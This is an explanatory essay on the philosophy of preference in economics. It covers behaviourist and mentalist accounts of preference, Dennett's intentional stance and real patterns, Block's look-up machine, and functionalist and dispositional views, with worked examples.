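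The drawback is that economists can no longer say, in their technical vocabulary, that Conor bought Coke because he preferred it. Clarke uses the example of Adam, who sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively, to show why they might not want to say this. Adam has no use for kitchenware, gets no pleasure from it and would much rather rent films. A model that exaggerates his preference for kitchenware may describe his shopping accurately, but we would be wrong to say that he bought another saucepan because of that preference.

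Clarke's proposal therefore protects the economist's models without supporting behaviourism about preferences in general. He agrees with most philosophers that ordinary preferences are more than patterns of choice. His definition of a T-preference even relies on ordinary preferences, since it covers only circumstances in which Eve has the ordinary preferences she actually has. He also sets aside the argument from belief.

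### Changing one choice and nothing else

Beck argues that if preferences are just choices, they can't play the causal role that economists give them. He uses Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to be surgical, meaning that it changes X alone and cuts X off from its usual causes.

One choice can certainly cause another in this sense. If you hadn't chosen to turn on the gas, you wouldn't have chosen to light it. But economists also connect preferences in a more systematic way. The independence axiom, an assumption of expected utility theory, relates preferences between things to preferences between gambles on those things. If L, L′ and L″ are lotteries, p is a probability above zero and ≽ means "is at least as good as, in her view", the axiom is:

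L ≽ L′ if and only if pL + (1 − p)L″ ≽ pL′ + (1 − p)L″

For example, a customer prefers coffee to tea exactly if she prefers "coffee on heads, nothing on tails" to "tea on heads, nothing on tails". Hausman takes the axiom to mean that her preference between the drinks determines her preference between the gambles, while some economists take the determination to run the other way. Beck asks what happens if a behaviourist adopts Hausman's reading and treats each preference as a choice:

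1. The customer chooses coffee over tea, and the coffee gamble over the tea gamble. Something inside her, which we can treat as a black box, produces both choices.
2. According to the behaviourist, her choice between the drinks also determines her choice between the gambles.
3. Suppose we intervene on her choice between the drinks, so that her hand goes to the tea, and leave the black box as it was.
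4. If her choice between the drinks determines her choice between the gambles, she will now choose the tea gamble.
5. But the black box hasn't changed, so it will still lead her to choose the coffee gamble.
6. She can't choose both gambles. So either her choice between the drinks doesn't determine her choice between the gambles, or nothing inside her does.

Something inside her must produce her choices. Beck concludes that the two choices are connected by a common cause, and that when economists talk about changing a preference, they mean changing something in the black box.

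This is a good argument against identifying a preference with a particular act, but a weaker one against identifying it with a disposition. Pushing the customer's hand towards the tea leaves her disposed to choose coffee. To change that disposition, we would have to change something about her, just as we have to change a glass, for instance by toughening it, to stop it being fragile. That change in her could affect her choice between the gambles too. A behaviourist could also treat the axiom as describing which dispositions go together, without claiming that one causes the other.

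Beck anticipates part of this reply. He agrees that there is no contradiction if changing the choice also means changing the black box. But he asks how the behaviourist's position would then differ from functionalism, the view that a preference is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role. The behaviourist can answer that she is describing what the box does, without identifying the preference with anything inside it. This difference is real, but smaller than the one Binmore or Samuelson seem to have had in mind.

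Beck also considers a reply that appeals only to the circumstances of choice. On this proposal, to ascribe a preference is to make claims of the form "in context K, she chooses x". Changing the context would then change the choice, so the context can cause the choice. Beck accepts that contexts affect choices, but he doubts that every explanation that appeals to preferences can take this form.

He gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's favorite outcome is that she defects while the other cooperates, followed by both cooperating, both defecting, and, last, that she cooperates while the other defects. Each player gets an outcome she prefers by defecting, whatever the other does, and this explains why she defects. But she can choose only her own move, not an outcome, so her preferences between outcomes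 are not choices she makes in the game.

The behaviourist could say that the player's preferences are dispositions to choose between the game's outcomes if someone offered them to her directly. The behaviourist might then test the explanation by making that offer before the game. The player's preferences would explain her move through choices in a different setting, much as the Martian explained lever presses by what he had learned in the maze. This works only if the outcomes mean the same to her in both settings, and winning at another player's expense may not feel the same as accepting a prize.

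### Program explanation

Beck thinks that mentalists can explain patterns of choice in a way that behaviourists can't. He relies on the idea of a "program explanation", which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described in 1990. Suppose a sealed flask of water cracks as the water boils. Some molecules struck the glass and broke it, but if they had missed, others would have broken it, because the water was boiling. The boiling explains the crack by ensuring that something would cause it. Jackson and Pettit say the boiling "programs" for a cause, although it isn't itself the molecular collision that broke the glass.

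Similarly, a preference might ensure that some mental process leads the customer to the soup, without specifying which. Beck argues that an economist who assigns someone a utility function covering many choices rules out every process that would produce only some of them. His example is Thoma's coffee drinker, who switches to tea before important meetings. An economist who ranks coffee above tea for her on every occasion, and treats this as a claim about what produces her choices, rules out the process she actually uses. He would be wrong even if he had seen her only on days without important meetings.

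Beck says behaviourists can't give such explanations because they refuse to say anything about the mechanisms behind choices. But the example shows this only for behaviourists who identify preferences with the choices someone has actually made. A claim about what she *would* choose also rules out some mechanisms. If she would choose coffee even before a meeting, then her choice doesn't come from a process that switches to tea before meetings. Similarly, calling a glass fragile implies that its molecular structure will give way under a blow, even if we don't know what that structure is.

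A behaviourist who thinks of preferences as dispositions can use program explanations, as long as she accepts that there are mechanisms for the dispositions to program for. She can explain why a customer has chosen soup over salad at twenty lunches in a row by saying that the customer is steadily disposed to choose soup. This rules out the explanations that the choices were luck or that the kitchen kept running out of salad. But it doesn't explain why the customer has that disposition.

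The mentalist may not explain a single lunch choice much better. Hausman thinks that a preference is a ranking that takes into account everything the chooser considers relevant. Beck points out that, on this view, it is almost true by definition that a chooser whose beliefs are true chooses what she ranks highest. "She took the soup because she preferred it" is then a shallow explanation, even if the preference is a real mental state that caused her choice. We understand the choice much better if we learn that she had a cold and wanted something hot.

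## When does Dennett allow that a system has beliefs and desires?

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it has them. Like a behaviourist about preference, he didn't require any particular mechanism inside the system. But he thought that beliefs and desires were real. He also knew that his view seemed to count too many things as having them, since even a lectern behaves just as it would if it wanted to stay where it is.

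### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In an earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From what he called the physical stance, you use the laws of physics to trace the currents through its circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, you follow the steps of the program and assume that the machine runs as its designers meant it to. We do the same when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. But the best chess programs were already too complicated for their designers to predict this way.

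In the intentional stance, you assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, work out the best move, and expect it to make that move. (In philosophy, "intentional" describes states that are about something, as beliefs are. It doesn't mean "on purpose".) You need to know less than you would in the other stances, but your prediction can fail in more ways. Like a design-stance prediction, it fails if the machine breaks down, but it also fails if a working program plays badly.

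In *True Believers*, Dennett describes the steps of an intentional prediction:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a first guess, it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and includes whatever they think is the best way to get them.
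4. Expect it to do what would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

If a mouse sees a cat on its left and cheese on its right, we expect it to go right. We don't need to know anything about its training or its brain to predict this.

These steps offer a way around the circle between belief and preference. Savage used choices between many gambles for this purpose, but Dennett starts from what a person *ought* to believe and want. He defends this starting point by saying he expects evolution to have produced creatures that mostly believe truths and want what they need.

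When a prediction fails, we usually suppose that the person didn't hear, or doesn't speak English, before we doubt his rationality. With enough excuses like these, we could make any behaviour look rational, even Tony's walk into the shoe shop. Dennett guards against this by requiring a special explanation for every false belief. If a man watched somebody load a gun, we won't accept that he didn't know it was loaded unless he has an extraordinary story.

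### The lectern and the thermostat

In a lecture, Dennett raised a problem about the lectern in the room. If it were a rational agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, it would stay put, which is what it does. If that is enough for having beliefs and desires, everything has them.

The lectern would also pass the economists' tests. Whenever it could stay or go, it stays, so its "choices" satisfy the weak axiom, and a utility function that assigns 1 to staying and 0 to going fits them all.

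Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and picked its beliefs and desires to match. They don't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from "it stays where it is". Suppose porters carry it next door. An agent that believed the first room was the centre of the civilised world, and wanted to stay there, would try to get back, but the lectern won't. We could add that it now believes the room next door is the centre, but then we would again be choosing its beliefs to fit what it does.

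Dennett uses the example of a mouse to criticise B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who tried to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. A trainer rewards the mouse with food until it reliably takes four steps forward and presses a bar with its nose. Then he moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse has learned only a series of movements, it should take four steps and jab its nose into the air. If it wants food and thinks that pressing the bar will produce some, it should take a fifth step, which is what Dennett expects. Attributing a desire to the mouse lets us make a prediction that we would miss if we described only its movements.

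It is less clear whether a thermostat has beliefs and desires. "It turns on the boiler below 20 degrees" is shorter than saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder, and predicts just as much. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason to treat animals differently. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food unifies them. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism already covers every case.

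Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case, but he doesn't exclude it, because he sees no point at which a slightly better machine would suddenly acquire beliefs. He imagines giving a thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. He also lets it choose a fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. We can still predict much of what this machine does by assuming that it wants to keep the room warm, though no simple rule about a switch covers all of it.

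Its beliefs also become more definite. The original thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to different equipment, so little about it makes its states beliefs about *heat*. The improved machine would be hard to use for anything but heating.

A chess computer is narrow too, since it only plays chess. But its opponent has no short mechanical rule for predicting its moves. Dennett says the opponent can always refuse to take the intentional stance towards the computer, but will then lose to it.

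### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's answer to the lectern example relies on some descriptions being more efficient than others. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he made this more exact by measuring the length of descriptions. He printed grids of 900 black and white dots that formed five black bars, with various numbers of random errors. Sending someone such a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When the errors are few, we can send a shorter message that describes the bars and lists which dots are wrong. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it.

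The same test works for choices. Suppose a customer chooses between soup and salad 100 times, and that the rule "soup on cold days, salad on warm days" fits all but five of her choices. The full list takes 100 bits. But if we are writing to someone who knows what the weather was, we can send three things instead:

- The rule, which might take 20 bits in a code that we agreed on beforehand.
- The number of exceptions, which could be anything from 0 to 100 and so takes about 7 bits.
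- Which five choices were the exceptions. There are 75,287,520 ways to pick five choices out of 100, so this takes about 26 bits.

The total is 53 bits, a saving of 47. The rule would still save a little with 22 exceptions, but not with 23.

If the customer had tossed a coin each time, the rule would be wrong about 50 times. Identifying 50 exceptions takes about 96 bits, so the whole message would be about 123 bits, longer than the list. Other rules are unlikely to do better. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists but fewer than 2⁵⁴ messages of 53 bits or less, so fewer than one list in 70 trillion has a description that short.

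This undermines the tricks that let any choices count as consistent. An economist can always invent a preference that matches 100 coin tosses exactly, perhaps by relabelling the options, but describing it will almost certainly take about 100 bits, as many as listing the tosses. Dennett considers whether she could just call it "preference Z" and send one letter. He replies that a name has to belong to a general system that could name any list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so the names take up to 100 bits each.

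The chess computer does well on this test. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually lets us rule out about 90 percent of the legal moves. If the computer always picks from the remaining tenth, we save about 3.3 bits per move, or about 130 bits over 40 moves. We must subtract the length of our description of what the computer wants and how to find good moves, but only once, however many games it plays.

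However, the lectern also passes the length test, because a hundred "stays" in a row are easy to summarise. Its behaviour has a real pattern, but not a pattern of desire, since "it always stays" is shorter than any description that includes what it believes and wants. To show that a system has preferences, we have to compare the best description that mentions them with the best ones that don't. Computable versions of the stance are attempts to make this comparison exact.

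### Ross's defence of revealed preference

Dennett counted economics among the sciences that use the intentional stance. He thought economists predict behaviour by assuming that people are good at getting what they want in the market, and leave psychologists to explain how people manage it.

Don Ross, who works in both philosophy and economics, has used Dennett's ideas to defend economic method for three decades. Alexander Rosenberg had argued that economics resembles mathematics, with strict internal standards but no basis in discoveries about the world. In *Real Patterns and the Ontological Foundations of Microeconomics* (1995), Ross replied that economics is an empirical science, but that philosophers needed to revise their view of what it studies. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference* (2025), he argues that the intentional stance is the best defence of the core method of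 mainstream microeconomics, and that philosophers can learn how the stance works by watching economists use it.

Dennett's idea lets an economist treat a preference as a real pattern in someone's choices, which she can discover and be wrong about, rather than as a hidden inner cause. Ross (2022), in *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, describes minds on Dennett's account similarly, as patterns that people shape in one another by expecting each other to make sense. He also argues that behaviourism is essentially a method, not a theory of what exists, and that it is the method to use if differences in behaviour come mostly from the environment. On this reading, a behaviourist can still think that preferences are real. But Ross doesn't want economists to ignore psychology, and he dismisses Gul and Pesendorfer's case for doing so as "isolationist bluster".

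If someone's preferences just summarise her choices, then none of her choices can be a mistake, which makes it difficult to use revealed preference theory to give advice. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, reject this view of preferences as naive, because real choices contain plenty of inconsistency and noise. Their alternative, the "quantitative intentional stance", is a procedure for separating preferences from errors. The economist uses the best available evidence to estimate a person's attitude to risk and beliefs about the odds, works out what that person should choose in some other situation, and compares this with what the person does choose. A match counts as a gain in welfare and a mismatch as a loss.

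Suppose a woman's choices between lotteries fit a utility function equal to the square root of her money. She has $100 and knows she has a one-in-five chance of losing $64. Without insurance her expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, the same as the utility of having $84.64 for certain. Full insurance is therefore worth $15.36 to her. If an insurer offers it for $14 and she declines, the economist records a loss of $1.36. If she buys it for $18, the loss is $2.64.

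On this approach "she bought it because she preferred it" can be false, since the evidence for her preference comes from the lotteries, not the purchase. But the economist has to decide which choices reveal the preference and which might be errors. The economist could instead take the woman's insurance purchases as the guide and conclude that she chose badly among the lotteries. Relying on the lotteries is easier to defend if they were simple, the stakes were real and she made many choices.

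In *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2021), Ross argues that economists should not assess whether people are rational in general, and that their advice is meant for public and corporate policy, not for running one's own life.

### Does it depend on who is looking?

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it. This suggests that a thermostat might have desires relative to a puzzled householder but not relative to the engineer who built it. A clever enough physicist might not need to attribute desires even to us. Dennett later admitted that he had invited this reading, and he rejected it. He says that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

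He supports this with an example he credits to Robert Nozick. Imagined Martians can predict everything we do by calculating the movements of particles. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and foresee every motion of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with other movements or through another person, and the market would have reacted the same way. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern.

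He then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is coming home early and bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human, listening to the call, predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the course of every vehicle on the way, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

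The length test helps Dennett here, because a description is the same length for a human and a Martian who use the same code. But the length does depend on the code: "soup on cold days" is a short rule only if the code has a short expression for cold days. By a standard result, switching from one general-purpose code to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. That number hardly matters for a million choices, but for 100 it could exceed the number of bits the rule saves. So whether a short record contains a pattern can depend on the code, though not on anyone's opinion.

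Dennett accepted a "loose but unbreakable link" between patterns and observers. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse finds it unclear how realist this leaves Dennett's view of patterns. He proposes a test based on the physical system as well as the data, which is how hard it is to interpret the system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do this.

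### When two patterns fit equally well

Suppose Jones and Brown each have a 20-bit rule for the customer's 100 choices. Each rule has five exceptions, and the two rules share none of them. Each rule takes 53 bits with its exceptions included, so both patterns are real by the length test. The rules disagree on ten choices, and each gets five of those right. The next time they disagree, we have no reason, based on the record, to prefer one over the other.

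We could also send both rules and add one bit for each of the ten disputed choices. This takes about 50 bits, slightly fewer than either rule alone. But this description doesn't predict what the customer will choose where the rules disagree, so we can't use it to decide which rule gives the customer's real preference.

Dennett thinks two observers can attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person and both predict most of what she does. In his example, Jones and Brown do this with Ella, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will take her own life. If she does, as Brown predicted, Dennett says this doesn't prove Brown's interpretation better overall, since Brown has been wrong on other occasions when Jones was right. There may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs and desires.

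The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that two interpretations can be equally good, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett objects that Jones and Brown make different predictions, whereas converting a forecast from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change what it predicts.

In practice the tie might not last. *Brainchildren*, the Bactra Review's review of a book by Dennett, mentions a technique for building the smallest model that predicts as well as any model based on the same signal. With enough data, we could ask whether Jones or Brown comes closer to that model. But we rarely have that much data about one person, and the best model might contain nothing that looks like a belief or a desire.

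Economists already face milder versions of the problem. Harrison and Ross describe a study by Morten Lau, Hong Il Yoo and Hongming Zhao, who fitted different models to the same people's choices at different times. Attitudes to risk looked stable under expected utility theory but unstable under cumulative prospect theory, a rival that treats gains and losses differently. Harrison and Ross also report simulations by Brian Monroe, who compared expected utility theory with a more general model in which people can overweight or underweight probabilities. Even when the evidence for such weighting was inconclusive, the choice of model could make a large difference to the estimated gain or loss in welfare, though it affected the size more than the sign. Monroe's remedy is to use the general model for everyone, because it includes the simpler one as a special case, but Jones and Brown can't do the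 same if neither rule includes the other.

This matters less to a behaviourist who identifies preferences with particular dispositions to choose. Either Ella is disposed to order the lobster tonight or she isn't, and Dennett agrees that a close enough physical examination could settle what she is about to do. But there may be no answer to which tidy set of desires best summarises all her dispositions. An economist who says that someone has an ordering, apart from some noise, is giving such a summary, and another ordering with different noise might fit just as well.

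### Does successful prediction show that anything is there?

People who believe in astrology also think they see patterns, and they have a detailed system for describing them. Dennett replies that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". People do win bets by making predictions based on beliefs and desires. He compares these predictions to an up-to-date nautical chart of the Maine coast, which is more useful to a sailor there than a road map of Kansas because it shows where the rocks are.

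He also argues that such patterns have causal powers. A restaurant window sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people there will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour. Vredenburgh and Beck borrow the same test of causation from Woodward.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, thought that beliefs were real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also matched a clearer one inside the brain, made of something like sentences. In reply, Dennett compares two ways of printing bars of dots. He made his first grids by printing exact bars and then adding errors. For another set, he scattered dots around five centres and repeatedly sharpened the picture by giving neighbouring dots the colour that most of them already had. Bars appeared again, though there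 were no exact bars to begin with. Similarly, evolution and learning could make people's behaviour fit a pattern of beliefs and desires without storing each belief separately in the brain. Ned Block goes further, arguing that a machine could behave just as we do and still have the wrong inner structure for intelligence.

Dennett partly agrees with critics who find such explanations empty. Skinner suspected that claims about beliefs and desires were too easy to fit to the data, like appeals to the dormitive virtue of opium. Dennett replies with a prediction that could fail: if you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than 900 will say 35. But he would expect the same of Martian mathematicians, so we learn nothing from the prediction about how human brains do arithmetic. He concludes that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology", because it takes for granted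 the intelligence that psychologists want to explain. He compares this to taking out a loan, which scientists repay when they find mechanisms that produce the intelligent behaviour.

Prediction can also succeed where hardly anyone would say there is a desire. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths, and used this idea to protect a water pump. Dennett's standard is how reliably the stance works and how much it predicts, which for lightning is very little. He doesn't try to draw a line between such cases and real desires.

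By that standard, Dennett can disagree with a behaviourist about the man who always takes the option he wants least, because the intentional stance covers other behaviour as well as choices from menus. If the man grimaces at his lunch, tells his friends he would rather have had the soup, and asks a doctor why he never orders it, we can predict more of his behaviour by assuming that he prefers the soup. But if nothing he did or said in any circumstances would fit that assumption better than its opposite, Dennett would deny that he prefers the soup.

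## Does defining preferences by their causal role avoid the objection?

Dennett thinks a preference has to make some difference to what someone does or would do. Functionalists can disagree, because they think a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, including effects on other inner states as well as on behaviour. Two people could therefore behave alike in every situation and still differ in what they prefer.

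A vending machine shows how such definitions work. Suppose a cup of tea costs two coins, and the machine has two inner states, A and B. If it gets a coin while in state A, it gives nothing and switches to B. If it gets a coin while in state B, it gives a cup of tea and switches back to A. These rules fully define A and B. State B could be a raised lever in one machine and an electric charge in another.

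A preference for soup over salad would have a longer list of rules. The preference combines with the belief that both are on the counter to lead the customer to take the soup. If the customer instead believes that the soup has just run out, the two lead the customer to take the salad and feel disappointed.

The links to other states matter because what someone does about a preference depends on his beliefs, as Tony's dinner at Bella Napoli showed, and on his other desires. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), recalls an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that someone who wants an ice cream cone won't take one if he would rather not owe the giver a favour. Functionalists can mention beliefs and other desires freely, because they define these by their roles too.

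Functionalists also have an answer to the self-explanation charge. If the customer's preference is a state she was in before she chose, it is not the same fact as her choice. But if the role were just "whatever makes her take the soup", the explanation would tell us only that something made her take it. We learn more if the same state also explains her disappointment on the day the soup ran out.

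### A machine that looks up every reply

Block imagined a machine to show that behaviour alone doesn't settle what kind of mind something has. A user types remarks to the machine for an hour, and it types replies. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth.

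The machine can reply sensibly to anything the user types. Yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out only some ways of producing replies, such as looking them all up, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles from ours.

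Such a machine may be impossible to build. Block discusses a rough estimate on which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that behaviourists were trying to say what intelligence is, and that a counterexample can refute such an account even if nobody could build the machine.

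*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that we judge the machine unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. Block had considered one difference in behaviour. The machine couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished, but an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss recent news either.

To ask the same question about preferences with much smaller machines, suppose two robots choose lunches from menus of at least two dishes, drawn from a set of ten. One has a card for each of the 1,013 possible menus, with the dish to take written on it. The other stores a ranking, with soup first and salad second, and takes the highest-ranked dish on the menu. The cards happen to agree with the ranking, so the robots would make the same choice from every menu. If a technician swaps soup and salad in the stored ranking, that robot's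 choices change on all 256 menus that contain both, whereas changing one card changes the other robot's choice on only one menu.

A behaviourist has to attribute the same preferences to both robots, but a functionalist can say that only the robot with the stored ranking has a state that plays the causal role of a preference for soup over salad. An economist who only wants to predict what the robots will choose doesn't need this distinction until someone alters them.

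Block doubts functionalism and doesn't offer his look-up machine in support of it. He mentions imaginary beings that look and act like people but contain a crowd of tiny operators, who together imitate the way a person's inner states affect one another. Some functionalists insist that such a being has a mind, because they think inner differences can't matter if they don't affect behaviour. If Block is right about the look-up machine, such differences can matter, so functionalists need another reason to think that playing the right role is enough for having a mind.

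### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List defend mentalism against Gul and Pesendorfer's "mindless" economics, in which they find four mistakes. Two concern evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer treat the kinds of evidence open to economists as fixed, and they confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about, which is like thinking archaeology is only about pots.

Gul and Pesendorfer's position may also rest on the idea that what we can't observe doesn't exist. But physicists accept that electrons exist, though they see only the trails of droplets electrons leave in a cloud chamber. By Occam's razor, we shouldn't assume more things than we need, but Dietrich and List point out that we shouldn't assume too few either. The remaining mistake is to insist that every economic theory should describe people as maximising something. Kant thought space had to be Euclidean, but physicists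 learned from general relativity that it doesn't. Whether people maximise is also a question for research, and Herbert Simon proposed that they often settle for an option that is good enough.

A behaviourist could accept all four corrections and still deny that preferences are mental states. Dietrich and List therefore add a positive argument:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions could not be true unless something played the role of preferences.
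2. In a normal science, we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories could not be true without, unless we have reason to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that something real plays the role of preferences.

Dietrich and List need a further premise to conclude that this real thing is a mental state. A strict functionalist would say that playing the role is all it takes to be a mental state. Dietrich and List say only that playing the role *indicates* a mental state. This leaves open whether mental states have other essential features, such as how they feel to the person who has them. Dietrich and List therefore needn't decide whether Block's crowd of operators has a mind.

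Even with that premise, the argument may not trouble a behaviourist who thinks of preferences as dispositions. She can agree that something real corresponds to the economist's ordering, and say that it is the customer's disposition to choose. Physicists' best theories also refer to centres of gravity, but nobody thinks a chair's centre of gravity is one of its components. Dietrich and List need a reason to think that preferences are more like electrons than like centres of gravity.

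Dietrich and List discuss cases where different explanations fit the same choices. In a version of Sen's story, a guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, and the small one when only the medium and small ones are left. At home he would take the biggest. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may have complicated preferences about which apple to eat in which company. Dietrich and List think there can be a fact about which explanation is right, even if both imply the same choices. We might find out by asking him, or by seeing which explanation fits what we know about the rest of his behaviour.

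This is a good reply to someone who accepts only choices as evidence, but it is weaker against someone who counts answers to questions as behaviour, because she can say that the two possible guests are disposed to answer differently.

### Does the role collapse into behaviour?

Clarke's *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* (2020) argues that no sharp line separates mentalist and behavioural approaches. He thinks functionalist hypotheses collapse into hypotheses about inputs and outputs unless we restrict what counts as a "cognitive variable" (an inner feature of the agent that the hypothesis may mention), and he considers the necessary restrictions unwelcome.

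The vending machine shows how this can happen. Any machine that gives tea for every second coin must have some inner feature that fits the rules for states A and B. One might flip a switch whenever a coin drops. Another might weigh its coin box and calculate whether the number of coins is odd. If any such feature counts as a state, "it has states A and B" is true of exactly the machines that give tea for every second coin, even though it seems to describe their insides. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block also remarks that functionalists and behaviourists "need not be far apart in spirit", and notes that in the simplest version of functionalism, a table of inputs and outputs implicitly defines the mental states.

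The same problem affects the lunch robots. The cards in one robot all agree with a single ranking, and this agreement also fits the role of a ranking. To deny that the agreement is a preference, a functionalist has to add a restriction, for instance that we must be able to alter a preference in one place. With such a restriction, "she prefers soup to salad" is partly a claim about how the customer's mind is organised, and economists seldom have evidence about that.

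Clarke also objects that functionalist hypotheses make risky commitments about the plasticity of people's choices, meaning how those choices could change. For example, saying that a robot has a stored ranking implies that a single change could alter 256 choices at once. But this risk is also an advantage, because a claim that could turn out to be false is not a tautology. Functionalists can avoid the risk by letting any inner feature count as a preference, but then they say little more than a behaviourist who believes in dispositions.

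### Cars, committees and crabs

Guala finds Dietrich and List's solution "suspiciously simple". In his view, it shows that economists have been discussing mental states all along, but only because of how functionalists define "mental". He thinks economists who call for more psychology want instead to know how people make decisions. Early functionalists had roughly the opposite aim, since they hoped artificial intelligence would let us understand the mind without examining the brain.

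Guala denies that the belief-dependent dispositions he calls preferences are always mental, because the mechanism that produces them need not be psychological. He supports this with two choosers who have the same cyclical preferences for different reasons. One is a person who compares three cars, X, Y and Z:

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
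| Price | Y | Z | X |

Weighing the features against one another takes effort, so the buyer picks the car that is better on more of them. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price.

The other chooser is a three-member university hiring committee, whose members rank Dr Smith, Dr Jones and Dr Brown as the three features rank X, Y and Z. The university requires the committee to compare candidates two at a time by majority vote. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The car buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, but the committee's comes from its voting rule. Each member's ranking is consistent, so to remove the cycle we would have to change the rule, not how anyone thinks.

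Guala also attributes preferences to animals when their behaviour responds systematically to incentives. When mice have to work for different types of water, their behaviour fits a demand curve. Hermit crabs that get electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. But if Vincent would take the same amount of cocaine whatever the incentives, Guala would not explain his habit by a preference. This gives the word "preference" some content, because we can check whether behaviour changes with incentives.

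In his 2023 restatement, Hausman concedes that his own mentalist account covers only human preferences, while Guala's dispositions also cover committees, other animals and robots. But he argues that when a person's disposition to choose depends on what she would believe, that disposition is itself a mentalist preference. A strict functionalist could go further and say that a committee has a mental state too, since its disposition plays the right causal role. So part of the disagreement is about what to call "mental".

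Guala thinks the question is also about which parts of an explanation belong to preferences and which to mental processes. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, gives people a utility function that is steeper for losses than for gains. The function describes how people are disposed to choose. Kahneman and Tversky then explain its shape by the way people simplify gambles before evaluating them. On Guala's view, behavioural economists can therefore study mental processes without redefining preferences as mental states.

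### Finer than any desire

In her 2021 paper, Thoma denies that preferences in choice models play the role that desires play in folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. She returns to the woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. The woman's flatmate can easily explain this by her desires to taste coffee and to stay calm.

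The flatmate has a harder time building a choice model. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", she chooses coffee over tea on one day and tea over coffee on the other. He can't say that she is indifferent, because on either day she would have looked for the drink she wanted if he had misplaced it. So he has to include the meeting in the options. To cover other mornings, he may also need to include how good the coffee is, whether it is running out, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. The model then ranks long descriptions, whereas people ordinarily desire simpler things, such as tasting coffee.

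Thoma then imagines the woman half asleep on a quiet morning, thinking only of coffee. She never forms an attitude to the more detailed option of having coffee on a day without a meeting when plenty is left. Her choices could still fit the model perfectly, since she would have made tea if there had been a meeting. Some psychological theories also don't require such detailed attitudes. In one that Thoma cites, a person's attention moves at random among the features of the options, and the person decides when their accumulated evaluations reach a threshold, so they might never consider all the relevant features together.

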